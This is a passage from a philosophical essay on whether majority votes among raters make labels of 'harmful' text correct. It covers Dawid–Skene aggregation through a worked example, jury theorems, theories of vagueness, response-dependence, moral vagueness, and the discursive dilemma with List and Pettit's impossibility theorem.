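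The method can improve on a simple count. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe three raters who choose between a category that covers 20% of items and one that covers 80%. Two raters choose the rare category and one chooses the common category. But the first two often choose the rare category by mistake, and once the calculation allows for this, the probability that they are right is only 0.11. The method gives no weight to a rater whose answers are unrelated to the item.

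The running example applies one round of the method to six blunt replies, which upset their readers for 5, 20, 45, 120, 600 and 2,000 minutes. The five raters apply their usual thresholds without any slips.

1. Use the share of "harmful" votes as a first guess at the probability that each reply is truly harmful. The shares are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They add up to 3, so the first guess is that three of the six replies are harmful.
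2. Estimate each rater's error rates from that guess. The third rater said "harmful" to the last three replies, whose probabilities add up to 2.4. This rater therefore caught 2.4 of the 3 harmful replies, or 80%. The chances that those same replies are harmless add up to 0.6, so the rater also flagged 0.6 of the 3 harmless ones, or 20%.
3. Use the error rates to revise the probability for each reply.

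The second step gives these rates for the whole panel.

| Rater (threshold) | Says "harmful" if the reply is harmful | Says "harmful" if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| First (10 minutes) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Second (30 minutes) | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Third (60 minutes) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fourth (240 minutes) | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Fifth (1,440 minutes) | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The first three raters called the 120-minute reply harmful and the other two did not. The probability of those five votes is 1.00 × 0.93 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.67, or about 0.20, if the reply is harmful, and 0.67 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.93 × 1.00, or about 0.05, if it is not. The two labels are equally common on the first guess, so the odds of harm are four to one and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Further rounds repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities.

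| Minutes of upset | First guess | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After four rounds, the method gives the 120-minute reply a probability of more than 0.99 of being harmful, although the panel split three to two on it. It ends up estimating that the third rater makes no errors, the first wrongly flags two thirds of the harmless replies, and the fifth misses two thirds of the harmful ones. But no rater made a mistake, because the votes depended only on the five thresholds and not on any true label.

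The verdict also depends on which other replies are in the batch. If the team drops the 5-minute and 20-minute replies and leaves the other votes unchanged, the same procedure drives the probability for the 120-minute reply towards 0 and treats the fourth rater as the infallible one. A larger batch would not help, because the result depends only on the proportion of replies with each pattern of votes.

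The method behaves like this because it assumes that every item has one true label, so any disagreement must mean that some rater erred. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a different way to combine ratings, explains that when the underlying quality is a continuous scale, the Dawid–Skene estimates still converge, but to whichever classes and error rates come closest to reproducing the pattern of ratings. Confident output therefore cannot show that the classes exist. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, who wrote software for the method, note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023) that the method's standard version often gives implausible estimates of exactly 0 or 1. They offer to estimate each item's true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

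The same thing happens with real safety ratings. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the method to two datasets in which dozens of people had judged each item safe or unsafe. It assigned a probability above 0.99 to one label for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised truly safe items only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli thinks the method wrongly treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence. He concedes that someone who believes in a hidden true label could say the method was working as intended, and nothing in the votes rules that out.

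The votes also do not establish Condorcet's second premise, that raters are reliable. If we swap all the true labels and turn every accurate rater into an equally inaccurate one, the model fits the data just as well. In *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, Bob Carpenter therefore starts his program from the assumption that raters are mostly right. Pullin and colleagues build in a weaker assumption, that a rater picks the correct class about 60% of the time.

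Later methods still assume a hidden label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on rater disagreement, describes one called NUTMEG, which estimates a separate label for each demographic group. Its labels can differ between groups, but it cannot represent a text as borderline within a group.

### If there is no fact

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative "the main metaphysical assumption" of such theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct alternative could rest on moral facts that a society constructs, provided it constructs them before the vote. On standard supervaluationism, however, the 60-minute reply has no correct label, so the probability that a rater picks the correct one is zero, and adding more raters cannot make the majority converge on it.

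Large panels would still agree with each other, but only because each is a good sample of the same population. If 60% of all potential raters would call the reply harmful, the majority of a random panel of 1,001 will almost certainly call it harmful too, and so will the majority of the next panel. The team's labels would grow more stable as it hired more people, even if there were no fact about whether the reply is harmful, and the team could easily mistake this for growing accuracy.

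### If there is a fact that nobody can know

If epistemicism is true, there is a hidden fact, and the difficulty lies with the second premise. Suppose that the boundary is at 57 minutes, as in the earlier illustration of Williamson's view. Suppose also that the middle threshold among all potential raters is 60 minutes, so that fewer than half say "harmful" at 59 minutes and more than half do at 60. The 58-minute reply is then harmful, but most raters call it harmless. Their reliability on that reply is below one half, so a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to get it wrong.

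Reliability can be above one half on both sides of the boundary only if the raters' middle threshold falls exactly on it. Epistemicism gives no reason to expect this. If an epistemicist added that the boundary is the middle threshold, a large enough survey could find the boundary, so it would no longer be unknowable.

A team also cannot measure how reliable its raters are near the boundary. Organisers of a competition to guess an ox's weight can weigh the ox afterwards. A labelling team can test its raters only on texts with known answers, and those are clear cases, since otherwise nobody would know the answers. A rater who gets 95% of them right can recognise clear cases, but may not be right 95% of the time, or even 51%, at 58 minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general point that even an unlimited number of voters can be wrong if everything that influences them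 leaves the truth open.

The third premise is also doubtful. Raters who never speak to each other can still err together because, according to the encyclopedia entry, a shared language and shared concepts influence all their votes. The project's instructions do too. Suppose the instructions help on five texts out of six, where each rater has a reliability of 0.8, and mislead on the sixth, where it is 0.2. Each rater's average reliability is still 0.7. But five raters now reach the right majority with probability 0.795 instead of 0.837, and no panel, however large, can do better than five in six. On the texts where the instructions mislead, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

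The size of this effect in a real project is hard to know. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that correlated votes can substantially weaken the benefit of a large electorate, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) says that modelling such dependence both rigorously and practically remains a challenge. Sasahara and colleagues note that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one, and that shared errors make unanimously wrong panels more common than they would be if errors were independent.

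Votes may be independent if we consider only texts that share the same influences, such as those on which the instructions mislead in the same way, but raters are no longer reliable on those texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises. It offers a weaker theorem that requires raters only to do well more often than badly across the whole range of tasks. Under that theorem, larger panels still do better on average, but they can do worse on some groups of texts. Borderline texts could be such a group, and a project's overall accuracy would not reveal it.

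### Clear cases and fading reliability

A defender of majority voting can fairly answer that most labelling does not involve borderline cases. The reply that upsets its reader for 10,000 minutes is harmful on almost every theory of vagueness. If tired raters mislabel it one time in ten, and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 99% of the time. A three-to-two vote on such a text means that two raters made a mistake. The evidence view is correct in these cases, and the Dawid–Skene method works as intended.

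The defender can go further and argue that there is no reason to expect reliability to collapse suddenly. Perhaps it is 0.9 at 10,000 minutes, 0.7 somewhat closer to the boundary and 0.51 right beside it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of the Dawid–Skene method in which a rater's chance of being right depends on the rater's ability and the item's difficulty, and falls towards one half as items get harder. The team could then make up for hard items by hiring more raters, although at a reliability of 0.51 it would need roughly 6,800 independent raters to be 95% sure of a correct majority.

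This picture is reasonable for items that are hard to perceive, such as a faint shadow on a scan. But GLAD's formula guarantees that a rater of positive ability has at least a one-half chance of labelling an item correctly, and that premise is in dispute. A team can measure something closer to the curve Uebersax uses for medical diagnosis in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, which relates the severity of a case to the probability of a positive verdict. For the blunt replies, such a curve would rise from almost 0 at one minute to almost 1 at 10,000 minutes. With enough raters, the team could draw it precisely and find the duration at which it crosses one half. That duration is the middle threshold, but the curve does not show whether the boundary of "harmful" is there too.

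So the defence works from the ends of the series inwards, but only as far as disagreement comes from slips and not from different thresholds. The votes alone do not show where that stops. Some projects avoid the question by discarding texts on which raters disagree. *DialToM* (2026), a test of how well AI systems predict the course of conversations, used the Dawid–Skene method to fix what it calls true labels and kept only 54.3% of the items in its harder part. Specialists then answered the remaining items almost perfectly, which is good evidence that those labels are correct but does not help to label the discarded items. A content filter cannot discard difficult texts, because people will still post them.

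An epistemicist can also defend listening to the majority by arguing that if usage fixes the boundary, the raters' answers are a small sample of usage and so must be some guide to where it lies. This is plausible, and it makes a boundary at one minute or 10,000 minutes very unlikely, but it does not show which side of the boundary the 60-minute reply falls on. The argument also changes the raters' role, since their votes now matter as part of what gives the word its meaning, not as independent reports about the reply.

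## Whether a community's judgements make a label correct

On the constitution view, raters' answers matter because they are a sample of the usage that gives "harmful" its meaning. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how something as untidy as usage could settle whether the 60-minute reply is harmful.

### Measuring usage

The philosopher Max Black (1937), in *Vagueness*, proposed measuring how people use a word by asking many speakers, on many occasions, whether it applies to a given thing, and dividing the number of "yes" answers by the number of "no" answers. He called the value this ratio approaches as answers accumulate the consistency of application of the word to that thing. If the five raters stand for all speakers, the consistency of "harmful" is 4 at 240 minutes, 1.5 at 60 and about 0.67 at 30. A graph of these values along the whole series is a consistency profile. The graph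 drops suddenly for a sharp word, but for a vague one it slopes through a middle region where the ratio is near 1.

Two years later, Hempel concluded in *Vagueness and Logic* that vagueness does not affect the ordinary principles of logic. Vagueness in Black's sense involves a word, the things it might apply to and the people who use it, whereas truth does not involve the people. Bertil Rolf, who wrote a 1980 paper on Black and Hempel, denied that behaviour can define vagueness at all.

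If 70% of speakers would call a reply harmful, it doesn't follow that "this reply is harmful" is 0.7 true. Black noted that his measure could be read as a probability, but the probability that a speaker will call a reply harmful is not a degree of harmfulness. When most people believed that whales were fish, "whales are fish" was not mostly true. Among informed speakers who differ only in their thresholds, the figure means that 70% of the thresholds are low enough for the reply to count as harmful. That claim about the speakers is completely true, but it doesn't make the claim about the reply partly true. Watson (2026) makes a similar point in *Vagueness: Two Myths* about a wall that shades from black to white in dots too small to see. Where nine tenths of the dots are black, it is completely true that 90% of the region is black, but this doesn't make "the region is black" 90% true.

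### From usage to a boundary

The constitution view therefore needs an argument that the pattern of usage determines a plain label, "harmful" or "not harmful". The obvious argument is as follows.

1. What "harmful" means depends on how people use it.
2. Their use of it consists of their dispositions to apply the word or withhold it.
3. So the pattern of those dispositions settles which replies are harmful, including the borderline ones.
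4. At 60 minutes, more people are disposed to say "harmful" than "not harmful".
5. Therefore the 60-minute reply is harmful.

The argument's first premise is hard to deny. Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, observes that facts about what words mean are not among the basic facts about the world. They must hold because of something else, and usage is the natural candidate. Usage has to include dispositions, that is, what people would say if asked, because nobody has yet described most possible replies.

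The problem is in the third step. If meaning depends on use, then two communities that used "harmful" exactly alike would mean the same thing by it. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, and it is a weak requirement. Rosanna Keefe compares it to a rule that identical exam scripts must receive identical marks, which examiners can follow without having chosen a pass mark. Many functions from use to meaning satisfy the requirement. The table lists six, treating the five raters as the whole community, and shows how many of their 50,000 verdicts on the 10,000 replies would be false under each.

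| When "harmful" applies | Shortest harmful reply | False verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Once anyone says so | 10 minutes | 1,730 |
| Once a majority says so | 60 minutes | 1,640 |
| Once four fifths say so | 240 minutes | 1,820 |
| From the average threshold upwards | 356 minutes | 2,168 |
| Once everyone says so | 1,440 minutes | 5,420 |
| Once everyone says so, with no fact either way where people disagree | No single boundary | 0 (but 7,150 are neither true nor false) |

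The last column suggests a reason to prefer the majority. Among the functions that give every reply a label, majority rule always makes the fewest speakers wrong, because it gives each reply the label that the larger group chose. This is a real argument for the constitution view if the best interpretation of a community is the one on which its members speak the truth most often. But if the aim is to have as few people as possible saying something false, the last row does better still.

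That row has its own difficulty, which Wright illustrates in *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following* with Williamson's invented word "dommal". The word applies to every dog and to nothing that is not a mammal, and Williamson left all other mammals undecided. People who understand it decline to say whether a cat is a dommal. But not all raters decline to label the 60-minute reply, and those who answer disagree. We would not expect this if the meaning of the harm term simply left that case undecided.

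### Williamson's hidden boundary

Williamson accepts that usage settles every case, but not that it does so by majority. His model of a hidden boundary requires the boundary to move smoothly as usage changes. Suppose the boundary for "bald" stayed at 3,832 hairs when usage shifted by the equivalent of 100 hairs, but jumped to 2,832 when the shift reached 1,000. Then 3,832 and 2,832 would be natural boundaries of a sort and 3,732 would not, which Williamson finds implausible. In a large population the majority's boundary usually moves smoothly, but so do the average threshold and the four-fifths threshold, so requiring smoothness does not settle which of the three is correct.

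Domosławski uses a roulette wheel to answer those who doubt that rough usage could fix such an exact boundary. The wheel is built so that the ball always comes to rest in exactly one of 37 slots. We can know this without being able to predict which slot, since that depends on friction, air resistance and the force of the throw. For the epistemicist, classical logic and the basic principles of truth similarly guarantee that there is a boundary somewhere, and rough usage can fix it just as a careless throw still lands the ball in one slot.

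The analogy will not persuade a supervaluationist, who denies that language works like the wheel. Breckenridge and Magidor's view lies between the two. According to Domosławski, they hold that usage leaves several candidate boundaries and that one of them is arbitrarily the boundary, though nothing about usage selects it. He thinks Williamson's model is simpler, since everyone already agrees that usage determines the candidates. But even if he is right, the model offers little to a labelling team, because nothing in it makes the boundary fall where most raters would put it.

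Wright doubts that a boundary nobody grasps could have anything to do with how people speak. He imagines priests who know that a certain phrase means "less than six feet tall", and acolytes who learn the phrase by copying the estimates the priests make by eye. When the last priest dies, the acolytes carry on much as before. Wright argues that the rule about six feet no longer governs what they do, because they are following only the pattern they learned. An epistemicist could answer that the boundary need not guide anyone, because usage is supposed to produce it. That answer is coherent, but it means the boundary doesn't help explain why the raters answer as they do.

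### When usage is undecided

Under Williamson's principle, a simple sentence is false by default when usage seems to favour neither its truth nor its falsity. Domosławski illustrates this with a made-up sense of "nice". Someone stipulates that every number above 15 is nice and every number below 13 is not, and says nothing about 13, 14 and 15. The stipulation treats these three alike, so either all of them should be nice or none should, and by default none is. The default has some appeal, since one would not expect the star Alpha Centauri to count as nice just because nobody excluded it.

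The default puts the burden on whoever calls a reply "harmful", but it doesn't specify how much agreement is needed. If usage is undecided only at an exact tie, three votes to two are enough to make the 60-minute reply harmful. If usage is undecided wherever competent speakers disagree, even the 1,439-minute reply is not harmful.

Keefe objects that Williamson should not need the principle. If "meaning depends on use" were enough to explain how words get their boundaries, there would be no cases left for a further rule to settle. Domosławski replies that the default only restates what Williamson had said all along, that someone 180 cm tall counts as tall because usage is liberal enough to include that height, and someone 179 cm tall does not because usage is not liberal enough. This reply clears Williamson of inconsistency, but "liberal enough" now needs explaining, and it means something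 different for each boundary in the table.

The result also depends on which word the team puts in its question. Undecided replies come out as not harmful if raters choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", but as not safe if they choose between "safe" and "not safe". John Burgess raised a similar problem about a patch of colour between red and orange. By default the patch is neither, but he thought that on the epistemicist view it has to be one or the other. Weatherson replies on Williamson's behalf that there might be further colours between red and orange. Domosławski thinks this would require indefinitely many of them, and suggests instead that if speakers treat every patch as either red or orange, fixing the edge of one colour fixes the edge of the other. That is true, but the undecided patches will be orange if the edge of "red" is fixed first, and red if the edge of "orange" is.

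Weatherson found a harder case in names. It is unclear which atoms belong to Kilimanjaro, so for any exact mass, "Kilimanjaro has this mass" is undecided and therefore false by default. The mountain would then have none of its possible masses. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, also doubts that the default can break the tie for Kilimanjaro, and mentions *i* and −*i* as a mathematical example. A severity scale for harmful text can have the same problem. If usage doesn't settle whether a reply is "mild" or "moderate", the default makes it neither, even when the scale has no grade in between.

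### An ideal jury

Watson agrees with Williamson that every borderline statement is true or false, but denies that a boundary separates the cases where a vague word applies from those where it doesn't. Watson thinks the cases where it applies are scattered through the borderline region because people use the word erratically there. They are like the black dots on a wall that shades from black to white, where every dot is one colour or the other but no line separates the two.

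To show what could make each statement true, he imagines a prosecutor who brings every possible use of a vague word before a jury of ideally competent speakers. The jurors know the context, the relevant facts and how people have used the word. The statement is false if they reach a consensus that it is false, and true otherwise.

This reverses Williamson's default. If the jurors divided as the five raters do, the 60-minute and 10-minute replies would both be harmful, though four of the five raters call the 10-minute reply harmless. On the stricter reading of Williamson's principle, no reply up to 1,439 minutes is harmful. The two rules would therefore give opposite labels to 1,430 replies from the same usage, and neither follows the majority.

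Watson's rule can make a statement and its negation both true. The jurors do not agree that "the 60-minute reply is not harmful" is false either, so by the same rule that statement is also true. As a defender of classical logic, Watson cannot accept both. To avoid this, the prosecutor would have to bring only statements without a "not", but then the label would again depend on the choice between "harmful" and "safe".

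Scattered labels are hard to believe in the series of replies. They would allow a reply that upsets its reader for 61 minutes to be harmless while an otherwise identical reply that upsets its reader for 60 minutes is harmful. Such reversals make some sense for baldness, because the arrangement of a person's hair matters as well as the amount. But the replies in the series differ only in how long they upset the reader. The five raters agree that longer is worse, and it would be odd if ideally competent jurors disagreed. If every juror followed that order in every verdict, the labels would not scatter.

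### Judgements under good conditions

Response-dependence is a more modest way to tie truth to judgement. Wright calls a concept response-dependent if people's judgements help determine, rather than merely track, what it applies to. In a simple version, to be red is just to look red to standard observers under standard conditions. His general formula for a concept F is that, if conditions C hold for a judge and a thing, the thing is F if and only if the judge thinks it is F. He adds four requirements to this formula.

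1. C must describe the conditions in substantial terms. "Conditions in which people judge harm correctly" would make the formula trivial.
2. C must not imply anything about which things are F.
3. The formula must hold a priori, so that it follows from the concept and not from a discovery about how reliable people are.
4. No further feature of what it is to be F, one that makes no reference to human judgement, may explain why the formula meets the other requirements.

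"Harmful" does not fit these requirements easily. A labelling team that admits only raters who correctly label certain test texts has built verdicts about harm into its conditions, which violates the second requirement. The fourth requirement is also hard to meet, because harm seems to consist in what happens to the reader, such as a sleepless night, which does not depend on anyone's verdict.

Suppose "harmful" meets the requirements anyway, and C requires judges to be fluent, fully informed, calm and attentive. All five raters qualify. The formula then implies both that the 60-minute reply is harmful, because the third rater judges that it is, and that it is not, because the fourth judges that it is not. A defender can avoid the contradiction by applying the formula only where suitable judges agree, or by replacing "the judge" with "most judges". Either change would work, so the formula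 gives no particular support to the majority. Wright does not use it to assign labels in the disputed cases. He thinks that if judgements help to set the standard, it makes no sense to ask what the standard requires once those judgements fall into disorder.

He also doubts that people apply basic vague words by following hidden instructions. A chess player can justify castling by citing a rule and showing that its conditions hold. For "red", the rule would have to be "if something is X, call it red", and the only X that works in every case is "red" itself. If there is no independent rule, then no such rule can settle whether a borderline shade is red. The argument is less secure for "harmful", since raters can give reasons, such as that a reply left its reader miserable all day. But their reasons do not normally specify exactly how many minutes the misery must last.

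### The community as judge

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the community a larger role. Kripke considers someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57, and asks what makes it true that this person means addition by "plus", rather than a function that matches addition for those numbers and yields 5 for all others. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about the person alone settles this. There is only the community's practice of accepting someone as meaning addition as long as that person's answers agree with other people's often enough.

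A rater who called the 10,000-minute reply harmless would fail that test, and others would wonder whether the rater knew the word. The fourth rater's "not harmful" at 60 minutes would raise no such doubt, so the practice Kripke describes allows either verdict there. Kripke also warned that he was not defining the correct sum as whatever nearly everyone would answer. The constitution view makes that kind of claim about harm.

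Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), objected to theories that take a community's shared dispositions as the standard for using a word correctly. On a dark night, a cow may look like a horse to everybody. If everyone is then disposed to say "horse", such a theory implies that the word covers cows on dark nights as well as horses, though it is more natural to say that everyone has made the same mistake.

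Requiring good light would rule out errors made on dark nights, but not every shared error can be ruled out so easily. Domosławski points out that whole populations can be mistaken about the moral status of slavery, and that people who took whales for fish were wrong because they meant "fish" to refer to a natural kind. He therefore distinguishes a narrow sense of usage, the pattern of what speakers accept and reject, from a broad sense that includes whatever else helps to fix what a word refers to. He admits that the broad sense is a catch-all, so it is not very informative to say that meaning depends on usage in that sense.

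The argument for the constitution view switches between these two senses of "use". The claim that meaning depends on use is secure only in the broad sense, but the premise about dispositions describes use in the narrow sense, which is all that a vote can measure.

### Which people, and under which conditions?

Even if a community's majority judgement makes a label correct, someone has to decide who belongs to the community. If a rater whose threshold is 1,000 minutes replaces the first rater, whose threshold is 10, the panel's thresholds become 30, 60, 240, 1,000 and 1,440 minutes. The majority then first says "harmful" at 240 minutes instead of 60. The label changes for all 180 replies from 60 to 239 minutes, although the replies themselves are the same.

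A whole community has uncertain boundaries too, so the problem remains even if the five people were only a sample. Suppose a website has 1,000 users, 600 with a threshold of 60 minutes and 400 with a threshold of 240. Most of them would call the 60-minute reply harmful. Then 300 people who are still learning English join, all with a threshold of 240 minutes. If they count, 700 of the 1,300 users say "not harmful" and the label changes. The correct label therefore depends on whether the newcomers belong to the community of competent speakers, and "competent speaker" is itself vague.

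A vague term could have a separate meaning for each group, or each person. Williamson resists going that far because people would then keep misunderstanding one another. As Domosławski explains, if one speaker's habits gave "bald" a slightly different meaning from another's, "he is bald" and "no, he isn't" might not be contradictory. Likewise, the third and fourth raters' disagreement over the 60-minute reply would disappear without either of them having learned anything.

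The choice of conditions raises a similar problem. If the third rater switches at 60 minutes going up the series but at 50 coming down, and the other four do not change, the majority's boundary shifts in the same way. This may happen even when both sessions are quiet and unhurried and the screen shows the same information. Shuffling the replies would add a third order without showing that its results are correct. A defender of the constitution view needs a reason why judgements made under one set of conditions, rather than another, fix the word's meaning. The reason cannot be that people judge harm more accurately under those conditions, since that would assume a standard of accuracy independent of their judgements.

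### Judging harm and predicting votes

Raters deciding whether a reply is harmful consider how long it upset the reader and how much that matters, not how other raters will vote. If "harmful" simply meant "what most of us would call harmful", each rater would have to guess what the others would say, knowing that they were guessing too. A unanimous panel would also be right whichever label it chose, regardless of what had happened to the reader.

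Defenders of the constitution view can avoid this form by separating what gives a word its meaning from what people think about when they use it. People who say "dog" are thinking about dogs, not English usage. Domosławski draws the distinction for "permissible". If people used the word differently, sentences containing it would express different claims, but the same actions would still be permissible in our sense of the word. Similarly, a change in usage could alter which replies "harmful" applies to without making any reader more or less upset.

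This removes the circularity, but it makes the vote less authoritative. If the raters are trying to describe what happened to the reader, the fourth rater can hear that the vote went three to two and say, "Most of us call it harmful, but it isn't." That may be false, but it makes sense. By contrast, someone who admits that everybody accepts certain notes as payment, and will go on doing so, cannot sensibly add that the notes are not money. People treat harm much less like money than we would expect if the constitution view were true.

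### Harm as a moral word

Calling a reply harmful often means saying that someone should not have sent it, so letting usage fix the boundary of "harmful" may seem less acceptable than letting it fix the boundary of "tall" or "bald", where little depends on the result. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) argues that epistemicism cannot explain the vagueness of moral words if moral realism is true. She uses "moral realism" to mean the view that moral properties are among the fundamental features of the world.

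Domosławski presents Schoenfield's argument through the case of Cheryl, who is 150 days pregnant and wants to know whether it is permissible to end the pregnancy. Suppose this is a borderline case of "permissible". If usage fixes where the word stops applying, a linguist who knew everything about how Cheryl's community uses it could in principle answer her question. But learning how people use a word does not seem a reasonable way to find out what is permissible. Schoenfield concludes that if morality is vague, the vagueness is in the world and not in language.

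A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raises another objection to the usage model. In Domosławski's version, the people of Kantopia apply "permissible" according to Kantian ethics, and the people of Utilitas apply it according to utilitarianism. If usage fixed meaning, the two societies would mean different things by the word, so they would not really disagree when one called an act permissible and the other denied it. But most people think they would. Two panels of raters who disagree about harm because they hold different moral views seem to be in the same position, yet the constitution view implies that each panel is correct about a different subject.

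Domosławski replies that Schoenfield's argument works only against a model that leaves out moral facts. A linguist could find out how much milk can be added to a glass of water before people stop calling it water, but chemists had to discover what water is. Moral facts could likewise help fix what moral words refer to. He builds on an account by Robbie Williams. Roughly, a community's word means "wrong" if judging an act to be wrong leads people to blame whoever did it, and the best interpretation of the community is the one that makes its members most responsive to genuine reasons. So if breaking Kant's categorical imperative is what really gives people a reason to blame someone, "wrong" refers to breaking it in both Utilitas and Kantopia.

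On its own, this would keep the meaning of "wrong" fixed, but epistemicists need it to shift slightly to explain why nobody knows the boundary. Domosławski therefore lets communities differ slightly in how strong a reaction has to be to count as blame. Each kind of blame corresponds to a slightly different property, and borderline acts have some of these properties but not others. Cheryl now needs moral argument as well as facts about language. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, also holds that recent arguments against an epistemicist treatment of moral vagueness fail.

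Domosławski's reply may successfully defend epistemicism, but it doesn't show that the majority's judgement is correct. On his account, a community that unanimously approved of slavery would still be wrong, and small differences in how people blame could move a moral boundary only slightly. A realist might object even to a slight shift, because whether "permissible" covers day 150 but not day 151 would still depend in part on how strongly the people around Cheryl tend to react. That seems no more relevant to her decision than their choice of words.

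Schoenfield's argument has less force if "harmful" is a purely descriptive word. Domosławski sets aside cases in which a moral question is vague only because a descriptive word is vague. If someone promises a blue rock and hands over one that is borderline blue, it is unclear whether they have kept the promise, but only because "blue" is vague. He also discusses scalar utilitarianism, which takes "better than" as the basic moral notion instead of "permissible". If a similar view is right about harm, all that matters morally is how bad each reply is, and the 60-minute reply is slightly worse than the 59-minute one whatever they are called. Usage could then fix where "harmful" starts to apply without deciding any moral question. The constitution view is most plausible in that case, though its defenders would still have to explain why the word starts to apply at the majority's threshold and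 not at one of the others.

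## When majorities on connected questions contradict each other

So far the raters have answered one question about each reply, but many moderation policies combine several conditions. Suppose a policy forbids replies that are both degrading and aimed at a person. Three new raters, Ana, Ben and Cara, read a reply that sneers at "people who write things like this". Ana finds it degrading and thinks it is aimed at the person who will read it. Ben also finds it degrading but thinks it attacks nobody in particular. Cara thinks it is aimed at that person but is rude rather than degrading. Each applies the policy correctly to their own judgements.

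| Rater | Degrading? | Aimed at a person? | Breaks the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the three raters has made a logical error, but their majority answers contradict the policy. For each condition, a majority says the reply meets it, yet a majority also says the reply doesn't break the policy. The team will remove the reply if it asks about the two conditions and infers the verdict from the answers, but will leave it up if it asks only whether the reply breaks the policy.

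The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed this pattern in 1986 in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges can accept each condition without a majority finding the defendant liable. The pattern became known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit called it the discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group that judges connected questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations back to Poisson in 1837.

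Majority votes on separate conditions can even overrule a unanimous verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice. In the same way, a team applying a moderation policy with three conditions could remove a reply that none of its raters thought broke the policy.

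In *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, Kopecky and Betz used computer simulations to study when majorities contradict themselves. They found that a wide diversity of opinion made inconsistency a significant risk, but polarisation did not. This makes sense in the extreme case where a panel consists of two camps and everyone in a camp gives the same answers. The larger camp wins every vote and its answers are consistent, whereas contradictory majorities have to be made up of different people.

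### List and Pettit's theorem

Other voting rules face the same problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule that meets three conditions can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are complete if, for every sentence on the form, the group accepts either the sentence or its negation. They are consistent if the group never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts every sentence on the form that follows from those it accepts.

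1. Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of answers, provided each rater's own answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
2. Anonymity: if two raters swap answer sheets, the result stays the same.
3. Systematicity: the rule treats all sentences alike, so if exactly the same raters accept two sentences, the group accepts both or neither.

Ana, Ben and Cara's answers are enough to prove the theorem for three raters. Two raters accept "it is degrading", two accept "it is aimed at a person", and two accept "it is not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three sentences or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "it is not degrading" and "it is both", which also contradict each other.

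The proof extends to larger odd panels by adding raters in pairs, one who thinks the reply meets both conditions and one who thinks it meets neither. On an even panel, "the reply meets both conditions" and "the reply does not meet both conditions" can have equal support, and then the group has to accept both statements or neither.

The weak point is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves call more controversial than the other two conditions. It requires the same number of votes for "degrading" as for "not degrading". A team might reasonably want more votes to label a reply degrading than to clear it.

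### From many points of view to one verdict

In their November 2026 paper, List and colleagues do not assume systematicity, and they apply the theory to vagueness. They use "perspective" for anything that assigns truth values to sentences, such as a rater or a way of making a word precise. A truth-evaluation is the set of sentences that a perspective counts as true. It is classical if it is consistent and contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. A profile gives one truth-evaluation for each perspective, and an aggregation function turns the profile into a single overall truth-evaluation. The overall evaluation need not be classical, since it may contain both a sentence and its negation, or neither, which leaves a gap.

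The profile consists of Ana, Ben and Cara's three answer sheets. But the theorems require a longer form than theirs. A form that contains two sentences must also contain their negations and their conjunction, so it includes questions such as whether the reply is degrading but not aimed at a person.

List and colleagues propose five conditions on the aggregation function.

1. Unrestricted domain: it gives a result for every possible profile of classical truth-evaluations.
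2. Consequence-closed truth: any sentence that follows from overall truths is also true overall.
3. Global unanimity preservation: if all perspectives agree about every sentence, the overall evaluation is the one they share.
4. Sentence-wise independence: whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives count that sentence as true.
5. Sensitivity: for each perspective, there is some profile in which changing that perspective alone would change the result.

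The third condition applies only when there is no disagreement, and the fifth requires only that no perspective be irrelevant. Yet only supervaluationism meets all five conditions. It makes a sentence true overall if and only if the sentence is true on every perspective. Majority rule fails the second condition, as the paradox shows. Under supervaluationism, the sneering reply gets no label on any of the three questions, because the raters disagree about each.

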